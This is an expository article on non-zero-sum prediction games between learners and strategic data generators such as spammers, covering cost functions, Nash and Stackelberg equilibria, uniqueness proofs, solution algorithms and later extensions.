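# Non-zero-sum prediction games between learners and strategic data generators

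## The two players and their cost functions

A prediction game is a mathematical model of machine learning in which the data can react to the learned model. It has two players, a *learner* and a *data generator*. The learner chooses a predictive model, such as a spam filter. The data generator, such as the senders of email, controls the data that the model will receive in use. Each player has a cost that depends on both choices. The game is *zero-sum*, or antagonistic, when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and non-zero-sum otherwise. The usual examples are spam, credit-card fraud and network intrusion, but the generator need not be a person. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) includes viruses that mutate until a drug no longer works on them.

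Spam filtering is the standard case. An email provider wants to catch spam and lose almost no legitimate mail. A lost business letter can be very costly to the provider, while a missed spam message uses some processing and storage. The spammer wants profit, so their goals are not exact opposites. Spammers earn nothing when a filter blocks a legitimate message, and every disguise reduces their profit. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that a spammer will not alter a message so far that it stops selling the product.

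### Why ordinary training fails

Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples from the past and assumes that future examples will come from the same probability distribution. Most theoretical guarantees about the model's accuracy depend on this assumption. It fails in spam filtering because senders write their next campaign with the filter in mind. Dalvi and colleagues recount how early naive Bayes filters, which add up the evidence from single features such as words, worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up the telltale ones with punctuation. Once the filters could detect these tricks, spammers came up with new ones.

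Frequent retraining does not remove the difficulty, because future mail depends on which filter the provider chooses. A low error on past mail is therefore weak evidence of a low error later. Methods for "concept drift" let the distribution change over time, but they assume it would change in the same way whichever filter the provider chose.

### From adversarial classification to prediction games

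Dalvi and colleagues responded with a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own utilities. The classifier loses when it misclassifies a message, whether malicious or innocent. The adversary gains when a malicious message gets through, loses when the filter stops it, and neither gains nor loses from innocent mail. So even in this early version, the players' interests were not exact opposites. Dalvi and colleagues computed the adversary's best plan against an ordinary filter, then the best filter against that plan. They did not solve the general game for an equilibrium, because the number of available actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features and they thought it "highly unrealistic" to expect optimal play from the opponent.

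Other researchers in the same decade used *minimax training*, which means choosing the model whose loss is smallest under the most damaging allowed change to the data. A provider that trains this way prepares for the rewording that would hurt it most, whether or not any spammer would profit from it. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, cite the minimax probability machine, published by Lanckriet and colleagues in 2002, as an early case. That classifier uses only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimises the highest probability of error consistent with those figures. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, let an opponent delete up to K features from each example, and expressed the search for the best classifier as a quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves. Their opponent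 might be the changing vocabulary of spam or a camera with dead pixels. Minimax training is attractive because it covers such different cases without requiring the learner to know what the generator wants.

Worst-case training has a weakness in that it amounts to a zero-sum game, which assumes that a spammer gains as much when the filter destroys a hospital's appointment letters as when an advertisement is delivered. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) dropped this assumption and gave each player its own cost function, with both players moving at once. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the learner moves first. Their 2012 paper with Kanzow replaced a flawed uniqueness proof from 2009, and Brückner's thesis of the same year brought the two games together.

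### The model

The learner starts with n labelled messages from the past. The features of message i form a vector of numbers x_i, which might record which words the message contains. Its label y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learner chooses the parameters w, which consist of one weight for each feature. The filter blocks a message if its score, the weighted sum w·x_i, is positive.

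The generator replaces each x_i with a changed version ẋ_i. The labels stay as they were, because rewording an advertisement does not make it wanted. With Ẋ for the whole changed sample, the learner's cost θ_L and the generator's cost θ_G are

θ_L(w, Ẋ) = Σ_i c_L,i · ℓ_L(w·ẋ_i, y_i) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

θ_G(w, Ẋ) = Σ_i c_G,i · ℓ_G(w·ẋ_i, y_i) + ρ_G · (1/n) Σ_i ½‖ẋ_i − x_i‖²

The loss functions ℓ_L and ℓ_G turn a score and a true label into a cost for the learner and for the generator. The cost factors c_L,i and c_G,i are positive weights that express how much message i matters to each player, and each player's weights sum to 1. The term ½‖w‖² is half the sum of the filter's squared weights. It penalises a filter that relies heavily on a few features, and the regularisation parameter ρ_L sets the strength of the penalty. The last term of θ_G is the *movement cost*, the average over all messages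 of half the squared distance between the old and new versions. If the features record only whether a word is present, that squared distance is the number of words added or removed. A large ρ_G penalises movement heavily, so the generator moves little. Brückner and Scheffer used squared distances for both penalties in 2011, but Brückner and colleagues allow other penalties in both places.

Both formulas are proxies for the players' expected costs on future mail, which can't be computed because the distribution of that mail is unknown. The model therefore applies the generator's changes to the old sample and measures the costs there. Ẋ is the old mail as the senders would have written it with the new filter in mind, and the penalty on w keeps the learner from fitting this altered sample too closely.

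### Where the goals part

The two goals can diverge in three places, and the loss functions are the most obvious. In one version of the game the learner uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·z)), where z is the score, and the generator uses log(1 + e^z). The generator's loss ignores the label, on the reasoning that any sender, honest or not, suffers when the filter blocks a message. The formulas give these values for scores of +2 and −2:

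| Message | Score | Learner's loss | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, blocked | +2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Spam, delivered | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Legitimate, blocked | +2 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Legitimate, delivered | −2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The players want opposite outcomes for spam, but both want legitimate mail delivered, and their losses on it are identical. A zero-sum model cannot represent this shared interest.

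Because of cost factors, the players' interests may not be exactly opposed even when their losses are opposites for every message. A bulky spam message takes up a lot of the provider's storage but may be worth very little to its sender. The learner then gives it a large c_L,i and the generator gives it a small c_G,i, so a change that hurts the learner badly barely helps the generator.

Some costs fall on one player alone. Only the generator pays for movement, and only the learner pays the penalty on w. Dalvi and colleagues also charge the classifier for each feature it measures. Such costs can change the opponent's behaviour, as a small game in Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, illustrates. A defender decides whether to monitor a network and an attacker decides whether to attack. If the defender monitors and no attack comes, the defender bears the cost of a false alarm, α_f, and the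 attacker pays nothing. At equilibrium both players randomise, and the attacker attacks with probability α_f / (α_f + α_c + α_s), where α_c is the defender's gain from a detected attack and α_s its loss from a missed one. The dearer a false alarm is to the defender, the more often the attacker strikes. (In the prediction games above, by contrast, each player settles on a single action and does not randomise.)

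### One generator for all senders

The model treats all senders, honest or abusive, as one data generator. Brückner defends this by arguing that senders don't conflict with one another, since each wants its own mail delivered. He likewise treats the many filter providers as one learner. Brückner and colleagues point out that one generator controlling n messages has the same equilibria as n generators that each control one message and share a cost function.

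Merging all senders into one player hides how much they differ, since they all get the same loss function and the same ρ_G. As Brückner and Scheffer concede, most people who write legitimate mail never adapt their style to a filter, with the possible exception of newsletter publishers. Dalvi and colleagues dealt with this by forbidding any change to innocent messages. The prediction game can come close to the same result through the cost factors, because a generator with a tiny c_G,i on a message has almost no reason to change it. This requires knowing what values to set, however, and in their 2011 spam experiments Brückner and Scheffer lacked that knowledge and gave every message the weight 1/n.

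The model also omits rivalry among spammers, so it cannot represent a trick that loses its value once many senders copy it.

### What counts as a solution

Each player's cost depends on the other player's action, so neither can minimise its cost in isolation. A player's *best response* is the action that minimises its cost given the other player's action. For a spammer who knows the filter, it is the rewording that minimises the combined cost of the filter's score and the distortion of the message.

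Minimax training chooses the w that minimises the largest value of θ_L(w, Ẋ) over all allowed Ẋ. The learner plans as if the generator sees the filter and then makes the allowed change that is worst for the learner. The learner needs to know its own cost function and the limits on what the generator can do, but not the generator's cost function. The generator doesn't have to be rational, because no other allowed change gives the learner a higher cost than the one it planned for. The drawback is that the filter guards against changes no profit-seeking sender would make, and how serious this is depends on the application.

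A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions (w*, Ẋ*), chosen simultaneously, from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

θ_L(w*, Ẋ*) ≤ θ_L(w, Ẋ*) for every w, and θ_G(w*, Ẋ*) ≤ θ_G(w*, Ẋ) for every Ẋ.

At an equilibrium, the provider would not retune the filter if it learned what the senders were about to send, and the senders would not rewrite their mail if they learned the filter. Brückner and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for a learner to sensibly play its equilibrium strategy. Both players must act at the same time. Each must know both cost functions and all available actions, and each must minimise its own cost. There must also be exactly one equilibrium, which certain conditions on the cost functions guarantee. If there are two and the players aim for different ones, the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.

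These assumptions are demanding for a spammer, but Brückner finds it plausible that both players move simultaneously in outbound filtering, where a provider screens its own customers' mail. Senders who ignore the filter soon lose their accounts, so they have to guess it in advance. The provider also has to guess what senders will do, because other providers may block its server if it lets spam out.

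In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. In the spam game, the provider releases a filter and the senders then write the mail that suits them best against it. The learner chooses the w that minimizes θ_L given the generator's best response to that w. If several responses are equally good for the generator, Brückner and Scheffer have the learner plan for the one that is worst for the learner. The generator must know w and its own cost function, and must respond rationally. The learner must know the generator's cost function well enough to predict the response, but the equilibrium no longer has to be unique.

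Assuming that the follower knows the whole filter is usually a pessimistic approximation, since providers do not publish their security measures in full. The assumption fits best where a security company periodically ships a filter to its users and spammers can study each release until the next one appears. Brückner also treats the reverse order, in which the senders move first and the provider sees the new mail, without labels, before it trains. This case reduces to covariate shift, where training and test inputs follow different distributions.

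The order of moves also determines how much the costs that only one player bears matter. Suppose the players' losses are exact opposites and their cost factors agree, so that only the movement cost and the penalty on w keep the game from being zero-sum. If the players move simultaneously, the provider cannot influence the senders' movement cost. The Nash equilibria are then the same as in a zero-sum game where the other player's penalty is subtracted from each player's cost. If the provider moves first, its filter influences how much the senders reword, but their movement cost does not benefit the provider, so the two games are no longer equivalent.

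All of these solutions describe a single round, but the real contest goes on for years. Brückner divides it into a series of separate games, arguing that spammers rent networks of hijacked computers for one campaign at a time and want a profit from each. Under this assumption, no player accepts a loss now to learn about its opponent. But a spammer accepts such a loss when sending test messages to find out what the filter blocks. Brückner and Scheffer cite this probing as a reason to let the generator see the model in the Stackelberg game, which leaves out the spammer's losses from probing.

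## When a Nash equilibrium exists, is unique and can be computed

### Why several equilibria are a problem

The players of a game with several Nash equilibria may aim for different ones. In a zero-sum game this does no harm. Suppose (w*, Ẋ*) and (w′, Ẋ′) are both equilibria, and let θ be the learner's cost, which the generator tries to make as large as possible. Then

θ(w*, Ẋ*) ≤ θ(w′, Ẋ*) ≤ θ(w′, Ẋ′) ≤ θ(w*, Ẋ′) ≤ θ(w*, Ẋ*).

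Each inequality holds because a player cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium alone. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the costs in it are equal. A learner that plays w* against Ẋ′ therefore has the same cost as at either equilibrium.

This argument needs a single cost function that one player minimises and the other maximises. A very small prediction game shows that it fails when the players have separate cost functions. The game has one legitimate newsletter with a single feature, the richness of its formatting, which the sender can move in either direction from x = 0 to ẋ. The learner's filter has one weight w and gives the newsletter the score w·ẋ. Both players want the newsletter delivered, so both cost functions include the logistic loss log(1 + e^(w·ẋ)). The learner's cost function adds ½ρ_L·w² to this loss, and the sender's adds ½ρ_G·ẋ².

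With ρ_L = ρ_G = 0.1, this game has three equilibria. In the first, both players stay at zero. In the second, the filter penalises rich formatting and the sender writes plainly. In the third, the filter penalises plain formatting and the sender uses rich formatting. The costs are as follows.

| Filter w | Newsletter ẋ | Score | Cost to each player | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | −1.48 | −2.20 | 0.22 | yes |
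| −1.48 | 1.48 | −2.20 | 0.22 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | yes |
| 1.48 | 1.48 | +2.20 | 2.41 | no |

In the last row each player has aimed for a different equilibrium, and the filter blocks a message that both wanted delivered. The players have no conflict here and fail only because they cannot coordinate. As ρ_L and ρ_G shrink together towards zero, the cost of this mismatch grows without limit, while the cost at the two good equilibria falls to zero.

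### Existence

Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

- The losses ℓ_L and ℓ_G are convex in the score, meaning that they never curve downwards, and twice continuously differentiable.
- The penalty on w and the movement cost are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that their upward curvature stays above some positive number everywhere.
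- The set of filters the learner may choose and the set of messages the generator may write are closed, bounded and convex, and have finitely many dimensions. (A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

These conditions suffice because the score w·ẋ_i is linear in w when the message is fixed and linear in ẋ_i when the filter is fixed. Each player's total loss is therefore convex in that player's own action. Adding a strongly convex penalty gives it exactly one minimum, so each player has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the opponent's action. The function that maps any pair (w, Ẋ) to the pair of best responses is therefore continuous, and it maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it maps at least one point to itself. At that point each player's action is a best response to the other's, so it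 is a Nash equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues take the result from a textbook theorem by Başar and Olsder.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Standard penalties are strongly convex, and smooth losses can replace the classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 and is neither convex nor differentiable. To bound the sets, Brückner and colleagues confine w and each message to a ball whose radius can be arbitrarily large. Convexity of the message set is harder to satisfy because an email either contains a word or does not, so the model has to let the generator use fractions of words. Real spammers cannot do this, so the resulting filter is somewhat too defensive, though Brückner and colleagues expect it to be less defensive than one trained for the worst case.

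### From two players to Rosen's condition

The uniqueness proof first replaces the single generator with n generators, each of which controls one message and has the original generator's cost function. This game is equivalent to the original and allows a separate weight for each message.

Each of the n + 1 players has a gradient, which gives the direction in which that player's cost rises fastest as it changes its own action. The *pseudo-gradient* g is the vector obtained by multiplying the learner's gradient by a fixed positive weight r_0 and each generator i's gradient by a fixed positive weight r_i, then stacking the results. Because its parts come from different cost functions, g is usually not the gradient of a single function, as it would be in ordinary training.

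In 1965 the mathematician J. B. Rosen showed that a game of this kind has only one equilibrium if the pseudo-gradient is *strictly monotone*. Write a and b for two complete sets of actions, each consisting of a filter and n messages. Strict monotonicity means that

(g(a) − g(b))·(a − b) > 0 whenever a and b differ.

Strict monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose that a and b are two different equilibria. At a, no player can lower its cost by moving towards b, so g(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0 at b. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(a) − g(b))·(a − b) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

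Checking this inequality for every pair of actions is impractical, so the proof uses derivatives. A function of one variable is strictly increasing if its derivative is positive everywhere. The pseudo-gradient g has a similar test, which uses the matrix J of its partial derivatives, called the *pseudo-Jacobian*. J is *positive definite* if z·Jz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. If J is positive definite at every pair of actions, g is strictly monotone.

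In the newsletter game, when w = ẋ = 0, the matrix J has ρ_L and ρ_G on its diagonal and ½ in both off-diagonal entries. It is positive definite exactly when ρ_L·ρ_G > ¼. The two extra equilibria appear when the product falls below ¼.

### The flaw in the 2009 theorem

Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 proof also used the pseudo-Jacobian, but the mathematician Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. It split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices and showed that every eigenvalue of each had a positive real part. The flaw was to conclude from this that the eigenvalues of their sum also had positive real parts and that the sum was positive definite.

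Both steps would be sound for symmetric matrices, but a pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. Its upper right corner contains derivatives of the learner's cost, and its lower left corner contains derivatives of the generator's. The steps can fail for such matrices. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and its transpose both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2. A is also not positive definite, since z = (1, −1) gives z·Az = −2.

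### The proof of 2012

Brückner and colleagues repair the result by setting the weights to r_0 = 1 and r_i = c_L,i / c_G,i, the ratio of the two players' cost factors for message i. This makes the problematic part of the matrix symmetric. They then write J as a sum of three matrices, which contain the losses' curvature, the losses' slopes and the leftover curvature of the penalties. If z·Mz is never negative for any of these matrices M, and is positive for every nonzero z for at least one of them, then z·Jz is also positive for every nonzero z.

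The curvature matrix collects every second derivative of the losses. Let z_0 be the part of z that belongs to the learner and z_i the part that belongs to message i. If the two losses have the same second derivative ℓ″_i at message i, the weights make this matrix symmetric and its contribution to z·Jz is

Σ_i c_L,i · ℓ″_i · (z_0·ẋ_i + z_i·w)².

This is a sum of squares with non-negative coefficients, so it cannot be negative. It can be zero, for instance when z_0 = −w and z_i = ẋ_i, so proving the strict inequality requires something more.

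It comes from the slope matrix, which contains the first derivatives of the losses together with the minimum curvature of the two penalties. Write λ_L for the smallest curvature of the penalty on w and λ_G for that of the movement cost. The contribution is

ρ_L·λ_L·‖z_0‖² + Σ_i r_i·ρ_G·λ_G·‖z_i‖² + Σ_i c_L,i·(ℓ′_L,i + ℓ′_G,i)·(z_0·z_i).

The two penalty terms are positive, but the last sum can be negative and could outweigh them. Completing the square shows that the whole expression is positive for every nonzero z exactly when

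4·ρ_L·ρ_G·λ_L·λ_G > Σ_i c_L,i·c_G,i·(ℓ′_L,i + ℓ′_G,i)².

The remaining matrix contains any curvature of the penalties above their minimum curvature, so it is zero for squared distances. For other penalties, it contributes nothing negative as long as the weights r_i preserve its symmetry, which requires a condition on the cost factors or the movement cost.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem of Brückner and colleagues requires three conditions beyond those for existence. Let τ be half the largest absolute value that the sum of slopes ℓ′_L + ℓ′_G can take.

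- The two losses have equal curvature: ℓ″_L(z, y) = ℓ″_G(z, y) for every score z and label y.
- The regularisation parameters are large enough: ρ_L·ρ_G > τ² · Σ_i c_L,i·c_G,i / (λ_L·λ_G).
- Either the players have the same cost factors, c_L,i = c_G,i for every i, or the movement cost is separable, meaning that the cost of changing one message does not depend on how the generator changes the others.

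The last condition is mild in practice because a movement cost that sums the distances between old and new messages is separable. The condition also allows the cost factors to differ.

Equal curvature is more restrictive. Two functions with the same second derivative differ by a straight line, so for each label the learner's loss must equal the generator's loss plus a linear function of the score. The logistic losses satisfy this condition. For spam, the learner's loss log(1 + e^(−z)) minus the generator's loss log(1 + e^z) is −z, and for legitimate mail the two losses are identical. More generally, if the learner's loss depends only on y·z and has the same curvature at y·z and −y·z, the condition holds when the generator's loss is the same function applied to −z. The theorem would not cover a spammer whose revenue followed a quite different curve.

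A strictly zero-sum pair of curved losses also fails the theorem's conditions, which require both losses to be convex. If ℓ_G = −ℓ_L and the learner's loss curves upwards, the generator's loss curves downwards. Only straight-line losses can be exact opposites and still satisfy the theorem. A high enough movement cost might make the generator's total cost convex anyway, but the proof does not cover that case.

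The lower bound on ρ_L·ρ_G depends on how far the players agree. The slopes of their losses have opposite signs and partly cancel in ℓ′_L + ℓ′_G when the players want opposite things, but add up when they want the same thing. With the logistic losses, the sum lies between −1 and 1 for spam and between 0 and 2 for legitimate mail. If all the mail were spam, τ² would be below ¼ and the bound would be four times lower. Legitimate mail makes uniqueness harder to guarantee because the provider and sender want the same thing for it, which is also why the newsletter game has more than one equilibrium.

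### Nash logistic regression

*Nash logistic regression* is the prediction game in which the learner has the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·z)), the generator has the logistic loss log(1 + e^z), and both penalties are squared distances. The generator's loss is the learner's with every label set to −1.

For this game the bound takes a simple form. The penalty ½‖w‖² has curvature 1 in every direction, so λ_L = 1. The movement cost is an average over n messages, so λ_G = 1/n. The sum of slopes never quite reaches 2, so τ is below 1. Putting these into the general bound gives the sufficient condition

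ρ_L·ρ_G ≥ n · Σ_i c_L,i·c_G,i.

If every message has weight 1/n for both players, the sum is n · 1/n² = 1/n and the condition becomes ρ_L·ρ_G ≥ 1.

Unequal weights can raise or lower the required product ρ_L·ρ_G. Suppose both players put almost all their weight on the same 40 of 400 messages, divided equally among them. The sum is then close to 1/40, and the product has to be about 10. If the players put their weight on different messages, the sum and the required product are both small.

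With equal weights the learner needs ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_G. A generator that can change its messages with little penalty has a small ρ_G, so the learner must penalise large weights heavily. If ρ_G is 0.01, ρ_L must be at least 100. At equilibrium the learner's regularised loss cannot exceed log 2, because the learner could get log 2 by setting every weight to zero. Hence ½ρ_L‖w‖² ≤ log 2, and with ρ_L = 100 the length of w is at most 0.12. If the features record which words are present, a message of 100 different words then gets a score of at most 1.2, which corresponds to a spam probability of about 76%. The heavy penalty limits how closely the learner can fit the differences between spam and legitimate mail, although small weights do not in themselves cause errors, since only the sign of the score decides whether the filter blocks a message. Brückner and colleagues consider the heavy penalty sensible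 because a weakly regularised model would do badly anyway if the old mail is a poor guide to the new.

The same formulas show how much rewording the theorem allows for. With equal weights, and action sets large enough not to get in the way, setting the generator's gradient to zero gives

ẋ_i = x_i − (1/ρ_G) · ℓ′_G(w·ẋ_i) · w.

The sender moves each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weight vector w. It moves a message further if the filter blocks it firmly, because ℓ′_G, which lies between 0 and 1, is then close to 1. This lowers the message's score by less than ‖w‖²/ρ_G. Since ‖w‖² is at most 2·log 2/ρ_L and ρ_L·ρ_G is at least 1, the drop is less than 2·log 2, or about 1.39. In logistic regression the score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam, so at equilibrium the sender's changes cut those odds by less than a factor of four. If spammers can turn a near-certain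 block into a near-certain delivery, the theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

### The Nash support vector machine

The logistic loss never becomes completely flat, so every training message has some influence on the final weights, even one that the filter classifies easily. A support vector machine avoids this with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·z), which is exactly zero for any message on the right side by a sufficient margin. The hinge loss has a kink, however, and so fails the smoothness condition. Brückner and colleagues therefore designed a smooth relative of it, the *trigonometric loss*. For a chosen smoothness s > 0 it equals

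- −y·z if y·z < −s,
- (s − y·z)/2 − (s/π)·cos(π·y·z/(2s)) if y·z lies between −s and s,
- 0 if y·z > s.

The loss grows linearly far on the wrong side of the decision boundary and is zero far on the right side, and a piece of a cosine curve joins the two with no jump in slope or curvature. In the *Nash support vector machine*, the learner uses this loss with the true label and the generator uses it with the label −1, again with squared distances as penalties. The two players' losses have the same curvature. The bound is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that the inequality is strict, ρ_L·ρ_G > n·Σ_i c_L,i·c_G,i, because the slopes can now add up to exactly 2.

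### Two ways to find the equilibrium

If both players repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time, they may never reach an equilibrium. In the newsletter game, if w and ẋ both start at 1.48, each player's best response is −1.48. After both switch, the newsletter is still blocked. On the next round they both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. Brückner and colleagues use two methods that avoid such cycles, and both converge when the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold.

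One of them measures how far a pair of actions is from equilibrium. Given a filter and a set of messages, ask how much each player could save by changing its own action while everyone else stays put, and add up these savings with the weights r_0, …, r_n. This sum is called the *Nikaido–Isoda function*. Its maximum over all possible changes is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium, where nobody can save anything. Finding the equilibrium thus becomes an ordinary minimisation problem, which the algorithm solves as follows:

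1. Start with any filter and with the old messages unchanged.
2. Compute each player's best response to the current actions.
3. Move both players part of the way towards those best responses. Try the full distance, then a fifth of it, then a twenty-fifth, until the largest possible total saving has fallen by enough.
4. Repeat until the actions hardly change.

Moving only part of the way toward the best responses prevents the endless swapping, but each round requires solving several optimisation problems because every trial step needs new best responses.

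The *extragradient method* uses only gradients. A plain gradient step would have each player move downhill on its own cost as though the other were standing still, and this can lead away from the equilibrium. In the simplest example the learner's cost is w·ẋ and the generator's is −w·ẋ, with both actions being single numbers and the equilibrium at zero. Every simultaneous gradient step of size η then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), and the players spiral outwards. The extragradient method adds a look ahead:

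1. Take a trial step against the pseudo-gradient and, if it leaves the allowed sets, go to the nearest allowed point.
2. Shorten the trial step until the pseudo-gradient at its end still points clearly against the direction of travel.
3. Go back to the starting point and take the real step, using the pseudo-gradient from the end of the trial step.
4. Repeat until the actions hardly change.

Each player then reacts to where its opponent is heading. In the example above with a fixed step size, this changes the factor to √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any η below 1, so the players spiral inwards. No step needs a nested optimisation, and if the allowed set is a ball, returning to the nearest allowed point only requires shortening a vector.

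Both methods need a lot of computation. In timings on an email provider's mail, the line search usually needed only a few rounds, but its running time was up to 150 times that of ordinary training. The extragradient method often needed several thousand rounds, and Brückner and colleagues could not say which method was faster overall.

The number of features would also be a burden, since that provider's mail contained 541,713 distinct terms. Describing each message by its similarity to the n training messages reduced it to a vector of n numbers and also allowed curved decision boundaries. The generator then chooses points in this new space, and finding the actual email that corresponds to such a point is a hard problem with several possible answers. Only a spammer would have to solve it, because the learner needs just the filter.

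### The restart experiment

The bound on ρ_L·ρ_G is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the newsletter game, the theorem requires a product of at least 1, but the equilibrium stays unique down to ¼. To test how far below the bound uniqueness holds with real email, Brückner and colleagues ran both algorithms from different random starting points and checked whether they reached the same filter. They used equal weights, so the bound was ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_G. They tried four values of ρ_G between 1 and 64, and for each one they set ρ_L at values from twice the bound down to a small fraction of it. In each of 10 repetitions, they drew 400 emails, ran the extragradient method until it converged, and then tracked the distance between its filter and that of the line search over 40 rounds.

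When the bound held, the two methods always reached the same equilibrium, to within numerical precision, and they also did so when ρ_L was two or four times too small. At the two largest violations, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as factors of 8 and 16, but the legend of its figure lists ρ_L = 2⁻⁴/ρ_G and 2⁻⁶/ρ_G, which are factors of 16 and 64. The legend is probably right, since it gives the settings of the individual curves. If so, the experiment doesn't show where between factors of 4 and 16 these problems begin.

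Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that a second equilibrium could exist but be hard to reach from random starting points. Still, a provider that misses the bound by a small factor has some reason to think it would find only one solution. The equilibrium filter never coincided with the one produced by plain logistic regression.

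### Randomised players

All of these results concern players who each choose a single action. Real attackers often randomise, for example by padding malware with random strings to hide known exploits or by filling spam with random dictionary words. A learner can benefit from randomising too, because an attacker who does not know the exact filter has to change its messages more to be equally sure of getting through. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the Nash game to cover randomisation. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean and spread of every filter weight or of every message feature. The filter and messages are drawn at random from these distributions, and each player minimises the expected value of its own objective function.

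Existence needs slightly less than before. The expected costs must be continuous, and each player's expected cost must be *quasi-convex* in its own parameters, which means that the parameters with a cost below any given level form a convex set. For uniqueness Rota Bulò and colleagues again use Rosen's condition, and they arrive at

(ρ_L·λ_L + κ_L)·(ρ_G·λ_G + κ_G) > T.

Here λ_L and λ_G are the smallest curvatures of the expected penalties, and κ_L and κ_G those of the expected losses. T measures how strongly each player's gradient reacts to the other player's parameters. The two losses no longer need equal curvature, but T now has to cover the whole interaction between the players, including the curvature terms that Brückner and colleagues could turn into nonnegative squares.

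In the tested version, both players draw from normal distributions. The learner uses the ordinary hinge loss, and averaging over the random draws smooths out its kink, so the game needs no specially designed loss. The generator's loss is max(0, 1 + y·z), so the generator gains from every misclassification, including when legitimate mail is marked as spam. The players therefore lack the common interest that the generator's loss preserves in Nash logistic regression.

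An equilibrium always exists in this version, but it is not guaranteed to be unique. The filter adds a constant b to every score, and the learner's penalty does not include b, so the expected penalty is not strongly convex. Setting b to zero or adding a tiny penalty on it would remove this obstacle, though ρ_L and ρ_G would still have to be large enough to guarantee uniqueness.

Rota Bulò and colleagues chose not to do this because enforcing uniqueness may reduce the robustness that the learner is trained for. The sufficient conditions are met by raising ρ_L or ρ_G. A higher ρ_L constrains the learner more, and a higher ρ_G makes the simulated attacker weaker than the real one may be. In both cases the learner draws a looser boundary around the legitimate mail, which makes it less robust because an attacker needs fewer changes to get inside.

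This objection is convincing about the choice of ρ_G, because that parameter describes the attacker, and setting it to suit a theorem makes the model less accurate. A mismatch between equilibria is still a danger, but only if the opponent computes equilibria. For a learner that uses the game only to train a robust filter, how the filter performs against attackers who do something else matters more.

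Rota Bulò and colleagues test their randomised method against an attacker who knows the filter perfectly and moves each malicious example a limited distance in the most damaging direction, regardless of what an equilibrium would prescribe. They measure the share of malicious examples that the filter detects when it raises false alarms on 1% of legitimate ones. On two tasks with handwritten digits, 1 against 3 and 6 against 7, every method detected almost all malicious examples when the attacker left them unchanged. Under attack, the randomised method did about as well as the stronger rival on each task, which was the Nash support vector machine on 1 against 3 and a worst-case classifier that prepares for deleted features on 6 against 7. Across digits, spam and malware in PDF files, they report a better balance between detected attacks and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved.

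### Several learners facing one attacker

When a spammer writes one template for many providers, the learners are in a game with each other as well as with the attacker, because a change to one learner's model changes the attacker's best template, and that affects all the other learners. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) studies this for linear regression, in which each model predicts a number. N learners first choose their models w_1, …, w_N simultaneously, playing a Nash game among themselves. The attacker then sees all the models and makes one set of changes to the data, which every learner receives.

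Let X be the original data, X′ the changed data, y the true values and t the values that the attacker would like the models to predict. A fraction β of the test data comes from the attacker. Learner k minimises

β·‖X′w_k − y‖² + (1 − β)·‖Xw_k − y‖²,

and the attacker minimises

Σ_k ‖X′w_k − t‖² + ρ_G·‖X′ − X‖².

The attacker's best response has an explicit formula. Putting it into the learners' costs removes the attacker from the game and leaves N learners who move at the same time. But the formula contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's model, and the resulting costs are too complicated to analyse. Tong and colleagues therefore replace each learner's cost with a simpler function,

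‖Xw_k − y‖² + (β/ρ_G²)·‖t − y‖²·Σ_j (w_j·w_k)²,

which they derive as an upper bound on the true cost, up to a constant. They prove, again with Rosen's condition, that the game with these simpler costs has exactly one equilibrium and that all learners choose the same model in it, provided that they have the same data and the same set of allowed models and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Each learner can find this model on its own, by minimising

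‖Xw − y‖² + (β·(N + 1)/(2ρ_G²))·‖t − y‖²·(w·w)².

This is an ordinary convex problem, and it gets no harder as the number of learners, N, grows. The penalty on large weights increases with N, the share of malicious data and the distance between the attacker's targets and the truth, and decreases as data becomes harder for the attacker to move. N appears only in the factor N + 1, so five learners should each use the model that a lone learner would choose with triple the penalty.

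The uniqueness result holds for the approximate game, and no comparable result is known for the original one. It is also unclear how close the two games are. The derivation of the bound assumes that ‖a + b‖² ≤ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which is false when the two vectors point in similar directions. Because the models come from a bounded set, a large enough constant makes the bound hold. But almost any function would be an upper bound with a large enough constant, so the bound alone gives little reason to expect the two games to have similar equilibria. The proof that the equilibrium model solves a particular worst-case regression problem uses the same false inequality, and it has no constant that could be enlarged to correct the error.

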